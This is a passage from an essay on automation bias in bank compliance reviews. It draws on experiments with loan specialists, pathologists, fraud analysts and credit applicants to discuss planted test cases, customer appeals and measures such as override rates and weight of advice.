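Specialists made better decisions with less information, but only when the cut-off was right. A specialist who saw a 55 percent chance of repayment might refuse the loan because 55 sounded low, even though approving it was the better choice. A plain "yes" didn't distinguish that case from much stronger ones, so she was more likely to approve it. Specialists also decided about 7 percent faster than with the full score.

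The 50 percent cut-off was right because both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A bank that copied it would make a serious error. With the costs of £10,000 and £500, accepting and refusing have the same expected cost when *p* is about 4.8 percent, so the signal should change there. Haddad, at 1.8 percent, would be on the "accept" side, but a customer at 30 percent would not.

The AI alone would have been right 82 percent of the time, more often than any group of specialists. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, and the yes-or-no signal helped them partly by making them follow the AI more. Doing so could be harmful in compliance, where a reviewer may have important information that the software lacks. The experiment supports using simpler signals for routine comparisons, but it doesn't show that they would help a reviewer assess an unexplained inheritance. Asking for an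 early judgement had no systematic benefit.

### Caseloads and planted mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI at least two weeks later. They judged half the images under time pressure. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 percent of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

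Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. A cap on caseload therefore seems likely to reduce the worst errors, though this evidence comes from one medical task that did not test caps. A cap also has to come with more staff or fewer alerts, or customers will wait longer.

Reviewers don't have to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers. Many tried to check every one, at about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks.

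Software can also choose the reviewer. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, designed a system that predicts which analyst is likely to get a fraud case wrong and assigns cases within each analyst's workload limit. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. The nine analysts in each team were simulated, so the result doesn't reflect any effects of fatigue or resentment over how cases were assigned.

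#### Cases with known answers

Airports deal with the shortage of real offenders by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Banks could do the same with invented money launderers, and with innocent customers whom the software has scored too high. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a version for AI assistants, in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI's output to see whether people notice.

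Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that such tests can improve performance as well as measure it. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added screens that always contained a T, followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the regular screens, and false alarms remained rare.

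The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the tests. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter the tests contained more often. A bank that planted only cases of suspicious cash deposits might therefore do little to help its reviewers recognise a money mule. The realism of planted cases also matters. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some planted images as artificial, for instance because the weapon is somewhere no terrorist would hide it.

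Finding a letter is much simpler than reading a customer's file, so the gain in compliance screening is uncertain. Planted cases would still give a bank known answers to mark its reviewers against, which it otherwise lacks. The bank would need many planted cases, because a reviewer who gets 16 out of 20 right could have a true success rate from about 58 to 92 percent. It must also remove each planted mistake before it affects a real customer.

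### Evidence from the customer

Reviewers who can contact customers can get new information, which better presentation of the score won't give them. At £20 per contact, contacting all 50,850 flagged customers would cost about £1 million. Contacting only the 3,200 or so whom reviewers are about to refuse would cost about £64,000.

If four-fifths of the innocent people in that group can explain themselves, the bank avoids 2,000 wrongful refusals, which saves £1 million at £500 each. Even if 36 offenders get through with forged documents, at a cost of £360,000, the bank is about £575,000 better off. These success rates are guesses, but the bank would still gain if they were considerably worse. The reviewer would have to word her request like an ordinary check because of the secrecy rules.

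About 500 innocent customers would still be refused, some because they never saw the message. They need a way to appeal, and an appeal works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong.

#### Can customers spot the error?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the British regulator asked 8,860 adults to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. Participants had to decide whether to accept or challenge each one, and they earned money for correct answers.

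The researchers randomly gave each person one of four explanations. The plainest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from, and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second showed only the facts the algorithm had used and how important each was. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

| Decision | Correct answers with the plainest explanation | With the decision rule as well |
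|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepted | 96% | 97% |
| Rightly refused | 94% | 93% |
| Refused because of wrong data | 92% | 93% |
| Refused because of a single fact | 77% | 59% |
| Refused because the algorithm ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |

People were very good at noticing a debt record that didn't belong to the applicant. They were much worse at challenging bad reasoning, such as a refusal that ignored an income of £280,000, and seeing the algorithm's rule made them even worse at this. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule was sensible. Yet they were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision than people given the plainest explanation.

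A bank should therefore show customers the facts it used and make errors easy to correct. If Haddad's bank had recorded the sale of the flat as a cash deposit, he would probably notice if he saw the record. But a bank can't rely on appeals to expose a bad rule. If it published the rule, it might receive fewer appeals and wrongly conclude that its decisions had improved. An expert needs to examine the rule, as was the case with Robodebt's averaging.

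The experiment used imaginary credit applications, a simplified algorithm and only one example of each error. Its participants knew that mistakes were possible and had all the relevant facts in front of them. Real customers know their own finances better, but many get no explanation, and some won't have the time or confidence to complain. The experiment measured whether people recognised an error, which is only the first step in an appeal.

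### Measures of token review

The most obvious measure is the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that reviewers change. As the earlier calculation showed, a rate near zero is suspicious, but a higher rate isn't necessarily better. The radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's disagreed with it more often, including when it was right. A manager who saw only the override rate might have thought the radiologists had become better at catching the AI's mistakes.

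Rosbach and colleagues use a more revealing measure, which counts how often a reviewer drops a correct first answer because of wrong advice. It requires a recorded first judgement and a known right answer, so a bank could calculate it from planted cases. They also measure how far a person moves towards the machine:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

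If a reviewer first puts Haddad's risk at 20 out of 100, sees a score of 80 and settles on 65, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the score, so the weight she gives it is 0.75. That is reasonable if the score reflects evidence she had missed. If her weight is just as high on planted cases with wrong scores, she isn't distinguishing correct scores from wrong ones.

Time per case can reveal reviews too short for anyone to have opened the documents, but it is otherwise a poor measure of quality. The loan specialists were faster and more accurate with a well-chosen yes or no than with the full score, and the radiologists who committed to a judgement first behaved differently without taking longer. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a few files and seconds on the rest can also have an unremarkable average, so a bank should look at the shortest reviews of difficult cases.

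Reversals on appeal are better evidence of harm, but like complaints to the ombudsman, they depend on which customers come forward. A high share of successful appeals may mean that reviewers are careless, or that customers are submitting documents nobody had requested. The bank can distinguish these causes by recording whether the deciding evidence was already on file, which means the reviewer missed it, or arrived only with the appeal. If it arrived with the appeal, the bank should ask why the reviewer hadn't requested it.

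Comparing outcomes by group can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in any of the other measures. Suppose 10,000 of the invented bank's innocent customers have names that resemble those on a sanctions list, and the software flags half of them. It flags about 4.5 percent of the other 989,000 innocent customers. Reviewers clear 95 percent of the flagged customers in each group. The bank still wrongly refuses 2.5 percent of the first group and only 0.23 percent of the second, an elevenfold difference.

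Comparing only the reviewers' decisions would find nothing wrong, because the difference arose before they saw the files. Comparing overall refusal rates would reveal the difference, but those rates can also differ because one group contains more offenders, and in a small group a few cases can change the result. The bank would need to check a sample of refusals from each group to see how many were mistakes, then look for the cause in the name matching.
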